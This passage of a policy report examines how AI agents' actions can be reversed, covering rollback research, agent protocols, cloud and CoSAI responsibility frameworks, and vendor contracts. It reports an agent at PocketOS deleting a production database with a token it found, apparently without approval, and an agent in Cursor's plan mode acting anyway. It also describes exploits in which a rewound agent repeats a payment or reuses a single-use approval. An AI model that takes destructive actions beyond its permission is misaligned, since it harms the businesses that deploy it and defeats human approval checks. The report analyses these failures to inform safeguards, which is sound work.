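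POLAR avoids the problem by checking whether an action can be reversed before taking it. It searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed call but never carries out the sequence, which Kang and colleagues describe as a hypothesis about recovery, not proof. POLAR gives effects on the outside world a score of zero, so its strict setting blocks them. In simulated airline customer service, this raised the average task score by 0.11 to 0.18 points, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of six models. In retail, it lowered the score for five of the six, by as much as 0.24. An agent that refuses every step it can't dependably reverse will often fail to do what the customer asked for.

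SagaLLM is the closest of these designs to the furniture order. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a $5,000 budget. Each booking has a compensation on the provider's terms, such as canceling a flight for a fee. But Chang and Geng tested the system on planning puzzles about a family dinner and a wedding, not on real bookings, so no airline had to accept a cancellation. The tests show why an outside record matters, because a model that loses track of completed steps can't be relied on to compensate for them. When a traffic alert arrived at 1:00 p.m. in the wedding puzzle, DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to an airport he had already reached at 12:40.

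### Payments repeated after a restored checkpoint

Rolling back an agent can cause new damage at another company. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent sends the money again and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

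Banks and payment companies guard against accidental repeats by ignoring any request whose reference number they have already received. This works for ordinary programs, which send an identical request when they retry. A language model writes a new request and may choose a new number, in which case the bank treats it as a separate transfer.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with the agent software Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten that didn't restore one did. They had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the trials show that the failure is easy to produce but don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. They also searched reports about 12 agent frameworks and found related problems in all of them, including repeated emails and card charges. None of the frameworks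 guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

AgentRewind avoids part of this problem by restoring the steps before the chosen checkpoint from a log instead of running them again. But the agent abandons its work after that checkpoint and tries it again. If that work included a payment that the agent's notes don't mention, the agent could pay twice.

Rewinding an agent can also restore a permission it has already used. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an employee gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to when it received the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the server checked only that it was genuine, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used approvals. Rewinding the agent doesn't change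 the server's records, so the organization that accepts the approval has to keep that list.

Zheng and colleagues propose a similar record on the agent's side. A program between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call. After the agent was restored, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent tried to repeat a payment, the program would return the old receipt without paying again. If the recipient or the amount had changed, the program would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. They haven't built or tested this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. Crab, a system described in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), also returns saved replies so that a restored agent doesn't repeat finished actions. A simpler precaution for known payments would be to derive the reference number from the order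 number, so that it stays the same on every retry.

Once the duplicate has gone through, the sender needs the bank's help or Bob's consent to get the money back. If Bob caused the crash on purpose, he won't agree. The error isn't obvious from the bank's records, which show two valid transfers with different reference numbers.

### Cancel requests in agent protocols

Companies could make reversal easier by agreeing on a standard way to request it. The main agent protocols define a way to cancel work in progress, which is a form of containment.

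- **Model Context Protocol (MCP):** In the November 2025 version, either side can send a notice that it no longer wants the result of a request. The receiver should stop, but may ignore the notice if it has already finished or can't stop.
- **Agent2Agent (A2A):** This protocol lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. Version 0.3, from July 2025, has a command to cancel a task, but success isn't guaranteed, and a completed task can't be canceled.
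- **Agentic Commerce Protocol:** OpenAI and Stripe published this protocol for purchases through AI assistants in September 2025. An agent can cancel a checkout until the purchase is complete. After that, the seller handles refunds and can notify the assistant's operator about them.

In the furniture example, a cancel request could stop the courier's system while it was still looking for a van, but it would not undo a confirmed booking. For that, the courier has to offer a separate "cancel booking" tool. MCP allows this, but the protocol's hints don't cover which tool reverses another or what the reversal costs, so the agent has to work out the right tool, the fee and the deadline from descriptions that each company writes in its own way.

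A reasonable argument for leaving undo out of a general protocol is that a courier, a bank and a hospital mean different things by reversal, so a standard "undo" command would suggest a guarantee that many of them couldn't give. A protocol could still let each organization state its terms for reversal without guaranteeing that reversal will succeed. When the courier confirms the booking, its reply could include the name of the cancellation tool, the $40 fee and the Wednesday deadline. The agent would then have most of the information in the table above before it sent the email.

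### Shared rollback infrastructure

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes agent infrastructure, meaning shared systems and protocols outside the agents themselves that shape how agents deal with the world. Agents would rely on it much as websites rely on the shared security protocol HTTPS. The proposed tools for remedying harm include rollbacks and incident reporting.

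A deployer can't add an undo function to a courier's booking system or make a seller return money. Agents can also act faster than people can call each company in turn. A shared system could send one reversal request to every company involved, along with proof of who authorized the original action, and show which companies had complied.

Stock markets offer a precedent. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading, and some trades went through at absurd prices. That evening the exchanges canceled trades made at least 60% away from the earlier price and let the others stand, even those that were 59% away. They could cancel trades because their members had already accepted rules on clearly erroneous trades and because the exchanges held the records of both sides. Someone who had bought at a canceled price and resold the shares at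 a normal one could still be left worse off.

An agent's task has no exchange at its center, so the same arrangement is harder to build. One difficulty is that a company that allows reversals for 48 hours after an order must either wait two days before packing the chairs or accept the cost of taking them back. It will probably pass on that cost, so customers who never need a reversal will pay for those who do. A short reversal period for services that are cheap to cancel, with a longer one available for an extra charge, would be easier to accept than a single rule for everything.

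A buyer who regrets a purchase could also abuse reversal by blaming the agent, and the seller often can't see what instructions the agent had. Signed mandates would help with payments, but a seller would need similar evidence for bookings, messages and changes to data. Easy reversal could also make deployers less careful about what they let agents do, unless they still have to pay the cost.

The power to reverse actions is itself dangerous. An intruder who could send reversal requests to a dozen companies could cancel genuine orders, and an agent could send such requests by mistake. Each company would want to check the request and protect any later work that depended on the original action, as a careful restoration does within one system. Those checks would bring back some of the delay that the shared system is meant to remove.

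A voluntary system also covers only the companies that join. If the manufacturer belongs to it and the courier doesn't, the shop can cancel the chairs automatically but still has to call the courier to cancel the van. Card networks overcame this by making their dispute rules a condition of accepting cards. A large platform could do the same for agents by requiring every service it lists to state a cancellation deadline and accept cancellation requests until then.

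## What cloud shared-responsibility models assign

Cloud companies publish shared-responsibility models, which list the duties that fall to them and those that fall to their customers. These models are older than AI agents and mainly concern security, but some also cover backup and recovery. They are a reasonable place for a deployer to start looking for a general rule on who must restore data after an agent's mistake.

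### What stays with the customer

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware and basic software behind its services. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers the data they store, the settings they choose and the people and programs they let in. For example, AWS has to deal with a disk that fails in a data center, but a customer who leaves a database open to the public has to close it.

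The division of responsibility depends on the kind of service. A customer that rents infrastructure, such as a virtual server, installs and updates the operating system itself. On a platform service, the provider runs the operating system and the customer supplies its own code. With software as a service, such as online email, the provider runs the application too. Microsoft divides responsibility for reliability in the same way. It is responsible for the hardware when a customer rents infrastructure, but is responsible for the code only when the customer buys software as a service.

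Microsoft and Google Cloud both leave customers responsible for their data in every type of service. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* also makes customers responsible for accounts, access management and endpoints (devices such as laptops), and Google Cloud makes them responsible for access policies. So when an agent deletes a database with its deployer's token, the deployer, as the customer, was responsible for protecting both the data and the token.

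### Backups, retention and authorized deletion

AWS is the most explicit of the three about backup. AWS's *Reliability* says customers must manage the backup, versioning and replication of their data, even when AWS runs the whole database service. Customers also set their own recovery point and recovery time targets, which AWS says should cover disasters including human error. AWS itself promises to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep its services available.

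AWS also expects customers who use its backup product to manage their credentials and configure their backup plans, including how long to keep each copy. They must regularly test that they can find and restore particular recovery points, and make sure their employees have practiced doing so.

Microsoft provides "secure backup capabilities", while the customer develops and tests recovery plans, according to Microsoft's *Resiliency in the cloud empowered by shared responsibility and Azure Essentials*. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility for reliability* adds that customers must evaluate and configure the backup features themselves. This presumably includes setting how long backups are kept.

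Google Cloud's general guide to the model doesn't mention backup. It describes incident management as an area where the two sides' duties "aren't easily defined", because many incidents require the customer to work closely with the provider. Google proposes going further than shared responsibility with "shared fate", which includes safer starting configurations and a program, still in preview, that helps customers get cyber insurance. Insurance might cover some of the losses from a deletion but wouldn't restore the data.

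None of these statements separately lists deletion by an authorized user. Responsibility for it presumably falls to the customer, who decides which people and programs get access. The deletions at Atlassian and UniSuper were the providers' responsibility, because their own staff caused them. The models therefore assign responsibility by the cause of a loss, but recovery depends on who has a copy. Under AWS's model, Alexey Grigorev was responsible for backing up the DataTalks.Club database, but only AWS could see the snapshot from which it was restored.

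Companies that sell backup products state the customer's duty more bluntly. AvePoint's *The Microsoft 365 Shared Responsibility Model Explained* says that backup stays with the customer in all three kinds of service. ikuTeam, which sells tools for Atlassian's products, says that if someone accidentally deletes a critical project, "that's on you, not Atlassian." Both companies gain customers by stressing the danger, but they agree with AWS and Microsoft about the duty itself. The cloud providers also have a stake in the matter, since they wrote the models that limit their own duties.

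The misunderstanding the vendors describe seems to be real. *Shared Responsibility*, from IT-ISAC, an industry body for sharing security information, warns that customers may assume a software provider handles everything, including incident response, and can lose data as a result. PocketOS made a similar assumption when it trusted Railway's backups.

### Microsoft's version for AI

Microsoft has adapted the shared-responsibility model for AI by dividing an AI system into three layers. The platform layer runs the AI model, the application layer connects it to users, data and other software, and the usage layer covers what people do with the system. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. Microsoft runs most of a finished product such as Copilot, but still expects the customer to manage how people use the product and to secure any data it receives or generates.

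Microsoft treats recovery as one stage of a complete security plan and warns that a weak plan could leave a customer unable to restore critical services quickly. But it doesn't specify who should do the restoring when it explains the three layers. The general principle assigns the duty to whoever performs the restoration, so a deployer can't use it to determine who that should be.

Microsoft's *AI security best practices* refers readers to another model for autonomous agents. The software reseller SoftwareOne (2026) describes how Microsoft divides responsibility for Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Microsoft supplies monitoring, policy enforcement and audit tools. The customer configures them, decides what its agents may do and owns the outcomes of actions "taken under human authority". SoftwareOne calls this division reasonable but advises against treating it as settled. It is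 unclear, for example, whether the agent at PocketOS acted under human authority, because nobody there had told it to delete anything.

### CoSAI's layers and roles

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose contributors include Cisco, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which CoSAI's governing board approved on 26 May, extends the cloud model to agents in more detail. CoSAI complains that a deployer currently signs a separate contract with each supplier, so nobody oversees the whole system and each company blames another when something fails.

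CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers. The last column lists the parties CoSAI names as accountable in its evidence requirements for each layer.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable parties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business & Usage | Policies, training, regulation | Deployer |
| AI Information | Data, including what agents may read and keep | Deployer, model provider |
| AI Application | The AI product, its tools and safety systems | Application developer, agentic provider |
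| AI Platform | Services that host and run models | Platform provider, model provider |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider |

CoSAI defines eight roles, and the agent vendor may hold two of them. An application developer builds a product on top of a model, and an agentic provider supplies the software that lets an agent plan and use tools. The other six are AI users, governance staff, data providers, model providers, platform providers and the operators that run models for others.

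CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. It applies this rule to 17 components, such as user training and integration security, in tables that label each party as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved. These terms usually mean that the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. For access management, for example, the deployer is accountable and the platform provider is responsible.

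All 17 rows follow the rule. The deployer is accountable for seven components, and the application developer and the model provider are accountable for four each. The provider of an outside AI service, such as a chatbot that employees use, is accountable for one component, and the platform provider is accountable for one, its computing infrastructure. The agentic provider is accountable for none.

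CoSAI is less consistent in its evidence requirements, which name two accountable parties for three of the five layers (see the table above) without explaining how the two divide the work.

### Autonomy levels and intervention tiers

CoSAI also assigns accountability for an agent's behavior according to how independently the agent works, using six levels based on a scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | What people do | What the agent may do | Accountable for its behavior |
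|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carry out the whole task | Give information | Deployer or user |
| L1 | Start each action | Take single steps | Deployer or user |
| L2 | Approve plans | Act after approval | Application developer |
| L3 | Watch the agent work | Act within guardrails | Application developer |
| L4 | Handle exceptions | Act alone in one domain | Application developer and agentic provider |
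| L5 | Review afterwards | Decide across domains | Application developer and agentic provider |

Accountability for L4 and L5 agents, the hardest to supervise, is shared, which breaks the rule of one accountable party. The deployer remains accountable for setting these agents' limits and deciding when a person must step in. At L5, CoSAI advises deployers to get contract clauses that make the agentic provider accountable for decisions across domains.

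CoSAI then gives an example of how people could intervene, with the response time and authority for each tier.

| Tier | Intervention | Trigger | Response time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Soft guidance | Minor threshold breach | No fixed time | Automated |
| T2 | Active redirection | Agent nears a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| T3 | Pause and review | Policy breach | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
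| T4 | Immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander, who directs the response |
| T5 | Emergency shutdown | Existential risk | Immediate | Security chief or executive |

Every tier is a form of containment. A halt that takes up to ten seconds could come too late to stop a deletion that takes nine, even if the incident commander is already watching.

### What CoSAI leaves out

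None of the 17 components covers backup, rollback or restoration. The closest duties are stopping an agent and recording what it did. For agents at L4 and L5, CoSAI requires a test of the kill switch every month or after each deployment, but not a test restoration. It also requires logs of every tool call and its parameters. These would help a deployer work out what to reverse, but a log entry for a deletion doesn't contain the deleted data.

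A sample prompt from CoSAI for planning an incident response has the same omission. It covers ownership of "detection, containment, eradication, and lessons learned" but leaves out recovery, which incident plans usually put between the last two.

These gaps are in CoSAI's main document, and its detailed evidence requirements are in a companion workbook. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), CoSAI's separate incident response framework helps security staff detect, contain and remediate threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model. This focus on attacks may explain why CoSAI gives so little attention to ordinary recovery from incidents like the one at PocketOS, where the agent was not an intruder and its token was valid.

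CoSAI defines who is accountable but explicitly leaves enforcement, liability and "remediation obligations" to regulation, contracts and governance policy. It tells organizations to settle remedies in their contracts with each supplier. Even if CoSAI added restoration to its list of components, a deployer would still need a contract or a law to require anyone to carry it out.

### The PocketOS deletion under both models

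Applying the models to PocketOS takes some interpretation, because Railway wrote neither of them. The table treats Railway as an ordinary cloud provider. It treats Anysphere, which makes Cursor, as both application developer and agentic provider.

| Question | Cloud model | CoSAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to protect the token? | PocketOS | PocketOS, with access controls from the platform |
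| Who answers for the agent's decision to delete? | PocketOS, as the account holder | Depends on the autonomy level |
| Who had to keep a separate backup? | PocketOS | Nobody named |
| Who had to restore the data? | PocketOS, from its own backup | Nobody named |

The cloud model assigns responsibility clearly, but following it would have left PocketOS with three-month-old data. Railway restored the recent data, although it had no duty to do so under either model.

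CoSAI's answer to the second question depends on how much autonomy the agent had, which is disputed. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, says Cursor was in plan mode and should have waited for approval. That suggests L2, which makes Anysphere accountable. If PocketOS had turned approvals off and left the agent to work within guardrails, L3 would fit better, and Anysphere would still be accountable. But if a person started each action, the level would be L1 and PocketOS would be accountable. CoSAI expects the deployer to classify its agents beforehand, which would help only if the agent then behaved as classified.

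CoSAI says its framework replaces the question of fault with the question of which layer's controls failed and who is responsible for remediation. That works for repairing a faulty control, such as an Anysphere approval setting that let a deletion through. But the company whose control failed may have no way to restore lost data, and identifying Anysphere as that company would not have helped PocketOS get its data back.

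Railway is also hard to assign to a role. CoSAI defines an AI platform provider as a company that supplies infrastructure for hosting, training or running models. Railway hosted PocketOS's database, but the model ran elsewhere. Under a strict reading, none of the eight roles fits Railway, although the agent's action took effect on its systems.

PocketOS has a better argument if "platform provider" is read more loosely to include any cloud company. CoSAI expects platform providers to supply "robust" access controls that customers can use to enforce their own policies. Railway offered no token limited to managing web addresses, so PocketOS could argue that it had no way to restrict the token properly. This argument is harder to make under AWS's general model, which says customers should consider carefully which services they choose.

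### Whether clear layers settle disputes

Supporters of these models argue that companies should agree on duties before an incident gives anyone a reason to deny them. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) gives the example of a prompt injection attack that makes a customer service chatbot expose personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's known weaknesses, the platform provider for protecting the infrastructure, the application developer for the chatbot's guardrails, and the deployer for deciding which data the chatbot could access. Each can start fixing its own part without waiting for the others to admit fault.

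That would probably have prevented some argument after the PocketOS deletion, when Crane and Railway disagreed publicly about tokens and documentation. However, CoSAI doesn't measure how much time its framework saves, and its two real cases are weak support. In one, Air Canada had to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares. In the other, a customer got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Both disputes were between a business and its customer, so they don't show that dividing duties among suppliers would have settled anything.

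NHIMG, which publishes on the identities of software and AI agents, argues in *Why do AI agents complicate shared-responsibility models* that these models suit platforms, not software that acts on its own. A provider can secure its platform but can't decide whether a customer's agent should read email or trigger a payment. CoSAI agrees that the traditional split between provider and customer doesn't fit agents, and proposes adding layers. This works only if each failure can be traced to a specific layer.

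The PocketOS case shows why that can be difficult. The deletion involved PocketOS's token, Anthropic's model, Anysphere's product Cursor and Railway's API. Railway can say that it correctly executed a valid request, and Anthropic can say that it never had access to the database. Anysphere can point to the token, and PocketOS can point to Cursor's advertised guardrails. The loss came from a combination of parts, and fixing any one of several could have prevented it. Google Cloud acknowledges a milder version of this problem for ordinary software, since many businesses combine several kinds of service and have to work out how the controls interact.

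In *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, compares the customer to a driver, who is responsible for speeding or causing an accident. The comparison fits the choice to use an agent and give it access. It fits the deletion less well, because the agent chose how to pursue the goal PocketOS had set.

The supporters have the better case for duties that exist before an incident. Somebody has to store tokens safely and schedule and test backups, and a deployer is more likely to do this if it knows it is responsible. The critics are more convincing about recovery, because dividing up the causes of an incident doesn't identify who can restore the data. Making whoever holds a copy of the data responsible for restoring it, regardless of fault, could avoid much of this dispute.

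### A restoration row

The proposal below adds restoration to CoSAI's tables as two rows. A single row making the deployer accountable, as in the cloud model, would be simpler, but it fails when only the platform can reach the surviving copy, as at PocketOS. The proposal keeps CoSAI's rule of one accountable party and its labels for each party's role. "Platform" here means the company on whose systems the agent acted, whether or not it hosts a model.

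| Component | Model provider | Platform | Agentic provider | Application developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring from a copy the deployer can reach | Not involved | Support | Support | Support | Accountable |
| Restoring from a copy only the platform can reach | Not involved | Accountable | Support | Support | Support |

The agentic provider and application developer would support both kinds of restoration by supplying logs of what the agent changed. In the second row, the deployer would report the loss quickly and identify any later work that the restoration must not erase.

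AWS and Microsoft would name the customer in the first row because both leave backup planning and restore testing to customers. Google Cloud would probably do the same, since it leaves customers responsible for their data. CoSAI also points to the customer, since it expects the deploying organization to maintain incident response procedures, although it doesn't mention restoration.

None of them clearly assigns responsibility for the second row to anyone. Microsoft has a duty to provide backup tools for customers, but that duty doesn't cover using its own disaster copies on their behalf. Google acknowledges the need for close support but doesn't specify what a customer can demand.

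Platforms have good reasons to resist the duty in the second row. They make disaster copies to recover from their own failures, and extracting one customer's data can be slow, as it was for Atlassian. A firm promise might also encourage customers to stop making backups. A narrower duty would address much of this objection. The platform would have to check whether it has a usable copy, stop that copy from expiring and give the customer an answer by a fixed deadline. It could charge for the restoration.

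CoSAI already expects platform providers to commit to response times for their part in an incident, so adding a deadline for this answer would be a small change. With a four-hour deadline, Crane could have known by the night of the deletion whether to wait for Railway's copy or start rebuilding the bookings.

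## What vendor contracts promise about recovery

Unlike the responsibility models of CoSAI and the cloud companies, a contract can oblige a company to restore data. But most small businesses accept a vendor's standard terms without negotiating, and those terms leave recovery almost entirely to the customer.

The table compares the main terms of five contracts that businesses sign. AWS (2026) last updated its Customer Agreement on 1 June, and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) dates from 29 January. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, revised its *Terms of Service* in June 2026, and these terms also cover individuals. The table uses the 1 May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* shows no date.

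| Contract | Must the customer back up? | Data after the contract ends | Liability cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes | Usually retrievable for 30 days | 12 months' fees for the services involved |
| Railway, enterprise | Yes | No retrieval period stated | 12 months' fees |
| Vercel | Yes, in addition to Vercel's own backups | Vercel may delete it at once | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
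| OpenAI, business | Not stated | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, business | Not stated | Access ends | 12 months' fees |

None of these main terms requires the vendor to restore data after a customer's agent deletes it, so the table has no column for that duty.

### Responsibility for the account and for backups

All five contracts make the customer responsible for what happens under its account. Section 2.1 of the AWS agreement is the most thorough. It covers all activity by the customer, its employees or third parties, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", except activity caused by AWS's own breach of the agreement. The clause mentions "agents" among the third parties, probably meaning people and companies that act for the customer, but it also covers software agents' actions because they are activity under the customer's account.

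Under this wording, it makes no difference whether a deployer gave its agent a token or the agent found one. Jer Crane told his critics that PocketOS's agent had found its token. That might matter in an argument about fault, but it would not have made AWS responsible if AWS had hosted the database.

Section 2.3 of the AWS contract makes customers responsible for backing up their accounts and content, which "might include" routine archiving. In section 1.3, AWS promises to take reasonable measures "designed to help you secure" content against accidental loss. It would be hard to read this promise to help protect data as a promise to recover it.

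Railway's enterprise customers must also make their own backups and accept that the platform is not intended to be the only place they keep their data. PocketOS did almost exactly what this clause warns against, though it may have signed Railway's general terms instead. Similarly, Fly.io, another hosting platform, has no contractual duty to back up customers' data, according to ConductAtlas' *Customer Data Backup Responsibility*, a record from a service that monitors companies' terms.

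Of the five vendors, only Vercel states that it regularly backs up customers' content. It doesn't commit to a backup schedule, a retention period or restoring the copies for customers. It also excludes liability for deleted data if the customer's misconfiguration even partly caused the deletion, and a token with too much access could well count as misconfiguration.

### Service credits and support times

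Vendors do make promises about time, but these concern whether the service is running. Railway aims to keep its services available to enterprise customers 99.5% of the time, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If it misses that target because of defects in its services, it gives a credit against the next bill:

| Availability in the month | Credit |
|---|---|
| 98.5% to just under 99.5% | 10% of monthly fees |
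| 95% to just under 98.5% | 25% |
| Under 95% | 100% |

If Railway were down for two full days, availability would fall to 93.3% and the customer would get a free month, provided they reported the outage within 72 hours of discovering it. This credit is the customer's only remedy for the downtime. But a customer whose agent deletes a database with a valid command may not get even the credit, because Railway's servers are still running and Railway can argue that they executed the command correctly.

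Railway's databases have no service-level agreement by default, according to *Use Cases*, a page in Railway's documentation. The page advises customers to configure backups and practice restoring them, but it gives them no recovery deadline to hold Railway to.

Support times can matter more than availability. In its documentation, Railway has offered Pro customers direct help "usually within 72 hours", without a guaranteed target, while customers on cheaper plans rely on a community forum where a reply isn't certain. Railway destroys a soft-deleted volume after 48 hours. A Pro customer whose restoration link doesn't work could therefore get help within the usual time but a day after the data is gone.

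Customers still have to ask whether a hidden copy exists. In September 2026 pernorrgren, a Railway user on the Pro plan, reported in *Volume data loss* that every core table of a live application's database was empty and no backups were configured. The user admitted the missing backups were "a gap on my end" and asked whether Railway had a copy that didn't appear in the dashboard. Railway had publicly described its disaster backups more than four months earlier. The main text of the enterprise agreement wouldn't entitle even a larger customer to an answer by a particular time.

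Railway's public description of those backups probably doesn't create a duty either. The enterprise agreement has a standard "entire agreement" clause, which says that the contract and the documents it incorporates replace any earlier written or spoken statements. A customer who reads a reassuring blog post and then signs the agreement can rely on little beyond the agreement itself.

### Retrieving data after the contract ends

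An agent with enough access could close a whole account, and a customer may want to leave a platform after a bad recovery. In both cases, the contract's termination rules determine how long the data remains available.

For 30 days after a contract ends, AWS agrees not to delete the former customer's content because of the termination, and lets the customer retrieve it if the customer has paid its bills. This doesn't apply if AWS ended the contract for cause, for example because the customer's use posed a security risk. A company whose agent closed its account by mistake would probably have 30 days to retrieve its content, but a company that AWS cut off because its agent was attacking other systems might have no time at all.

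OpenAI's contract requires it to delete the customer's content within 30 days, unless the law or a written agreement requires it to keep the data. This is a maximum, unlike the 30-day minimum at AWS. Vercel may permanently delete everything as soon as an account ends for any reason.

These periods apply to data that still exists when the contract ends, so they don't help recover a table that an agent deleted the week before.

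### What a cap of 12 months' fees would cover

If a vendor breaks its contract, the customer can claim damages, within limits. Suppose a software company sells a booking system to 60 car rental firms at $300 a month each and pays $400 a month to the platform that stores its database. An agent deletes the database, the platform can't find a copy, and the company has to rebuild its records from emails and payment histories. These figures are invented but modest for a business of this size.

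| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff time to rebuild the records, 300 hours at $50 | $15,000 |
| One month's refund to each of the 60 firms | $18,000 |
| A year's fees from three firms that leave | $10,800 |
| **Total** | **$43,800** |

Twelve months' fees come to $4,800, or 11% of the loss. A cap of six months' fees, like Vercel's, would be $2,400. AWS counts only fees for the services that gave rise to the liability, so if the database accounted for $150 of the monthly bill, the cap would be $1,800.

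The company would be unlikely to get any of this. It would have to show that the platform had broken a promise, and executing a valid command from the company's own account probably doesn't break one. It would also need a kind of loss that the contract doesn't exclude, and in this example the exclusions matter more than the cap. Railway excludes the "loss, interruption, delay or recovery of any data", which appears to rule out the $15,000 in staff time. It also excludes lost revenue, which rules out the $10,800 and perhaps the refunds. AWS excludes the value of the customer's content, and Anthropic lists lost data among the damages it won't pay.

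OpenAI's business contract is somewhat more generous. Its exclusion of indirect losses doesn't apply if OpenAI breaches its security commitments, although the 12-month cap still applies. Neither limit applies to gross negligence or willful misconduct. The copy from 19 August 2026 in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) has the same exclusion of damages as the 2025 version.

Railway's liability limits also don't apply to gross negligence. A customer might argue that a platform was grossly negligent if it said no copy existed without looking for one. But the customer would first need to show that the platform had a duty to look.

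The AWS agreement also requires a customer to cover AWS's losses if a third party brings a claim over the customer's use of the services, and the cap doesn't apply to those payments. If a rental firm sued AWS over its missing bookings, AWS could require the software company to cover its losses. In return, AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to protect customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as a claim that AI-written text infringes a copyright. Those promises don't help a customer whose agent deletes its records.

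### Clauses on actions by AI

Most of the terms above would apply equally to a careless employee's actions. Since 2025, several vendors have added clauses specifically about software that acts for a customer.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since 8 October 2025, define "Actions" as steps the service takes on a user's behalf, such as operating software. The user is responsible for all Actions and accepts that they may not "operate as you intended". Anthropic takes no responsibility for losses from connected outside services. The terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous six months, so someone who pays $20 a month could claim at most $120.

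Anthropic's business terms have no separate clause on actions, but they make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for judging whether the model's output is suitable. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the liability cap to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. A customer that had paid $50,000 in those 12 months could recover at most $1,000.

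OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, apply to individuals and businesses. They cover "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, which can make purchases and send messages. Users decide how much access and authority to give these agents, are responsible for what the agents do, and must supervise them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. A separate clause makes users "solely responsible" for actions they take through connected apps.

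OpenAI's clause on purchases is unusual because it includes instructions for correcting errors. Users must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider, which may be able to reverse the payment, for instance through a chargeback. OpenAI doesn't commit to helping, and it offers no similar route for a deleted file or an unwanted email. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the new responsibilities for dots date from 30 September.

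Vercel's June 2026 update addresses other companies' agents most directly. Customers agree to be legally bound by what Vercel's own AI does according to their settings. They are also bound by the actions of any outside tool they "enable" to access Vercel, such as a coding agent with one of their passwords or keys. Vercel accepts no responsibility for any resulting loss.

The word "enable" may not cover a case like PocketOS. If an agent finds a forgotten token in a file, the customer could reasonably argue that it never enabled the agent to use Vercel. But Vercel's general clause makes users responsible for all activity under their account, so winning that argument might not help.

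Customers consent to actions by Vercel's own AI that are in line with their settings, which suggests that actions outside those settings are treated differently. A question-and-answer list in Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) includes the question of who decides whether an action was within scope. Vercel replies that customers are responsible for reviewing their settings, which doesn't answer the question.

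AWS's rules on payments by agents are the strictest. In May 2026 AWS added terms for AgentCore Payments, a tool for building agents that buy things. According to ConductAtlas's (2026) summary, developers must build in safety checks, such as human approval before a transaction, and verify that transactions are correct. They are also fully liable for payment problems, customer disputes and losses. AWS doesn't hold the money and takes no responsibility for the digital wallets, according to another ConductAtlas (2026) account of the change. The terms outlasted the service's preview, which ended with the 11 September version of the terms (ConductAtlas, *AWS Service Terms*, 2026).

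AWS's terms require checks before a payment and assign the losses afterwards, but they don't cover how a mistaken payment gets reversed. AWS fairly points out that it can't refund money it never held. The developer has to arrange reversals with the wallet provider and the seller, and AWS may stop supporting a wallet provider the developer relies on.

ConductAtlas' *User Solely Responsible For App Actions* (2026) counts clauses that make users responsible for their accounts and actions at 282 of 352 platforms. The category is loose and includes an instruction from the jobs site Glassdoor to keep passwords secret, so the count is weak evidence about agents in particular. The record also quotes a more useful clause from Anthropic, which asks users to make sure they have the authority to grant Claude access to an outside service before they do so.

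### How contracts signed in pairs leave gaps

Each of these contracts binds two parties, but an agent's mistake usually affects more. In most legal systems, a company can't enforce a contract it hasn't signed, with some exceptions. In the table, the booking company from the example above gets its agent from a vendor that rents a model from another company.

| Parties | Usual position under standard terms | What remains open |
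|---|---|---|
| Booking company and platform | The company answers for its account and its backups | Whether the platform must search its own copies |
| Booking company and agent vendor | The company answers for the agent's actions | Whether the vendor must supply logs or staff |
| Agent vendor and model developer | The vendor answers for its account | Any help for the booking company |
| Booking company and rental firm | Whatever the booking company has promised | Whether it can keep that promise |
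| Rental firm and platform | No contract | Everything |

The rental firm needs the bookings and the platform may have them, but the two have no agreement. AWS says it doesn't support its customers' own users without a separate agreement. The rental firm can only press the booking company, which can only ask the platform for the bookings.

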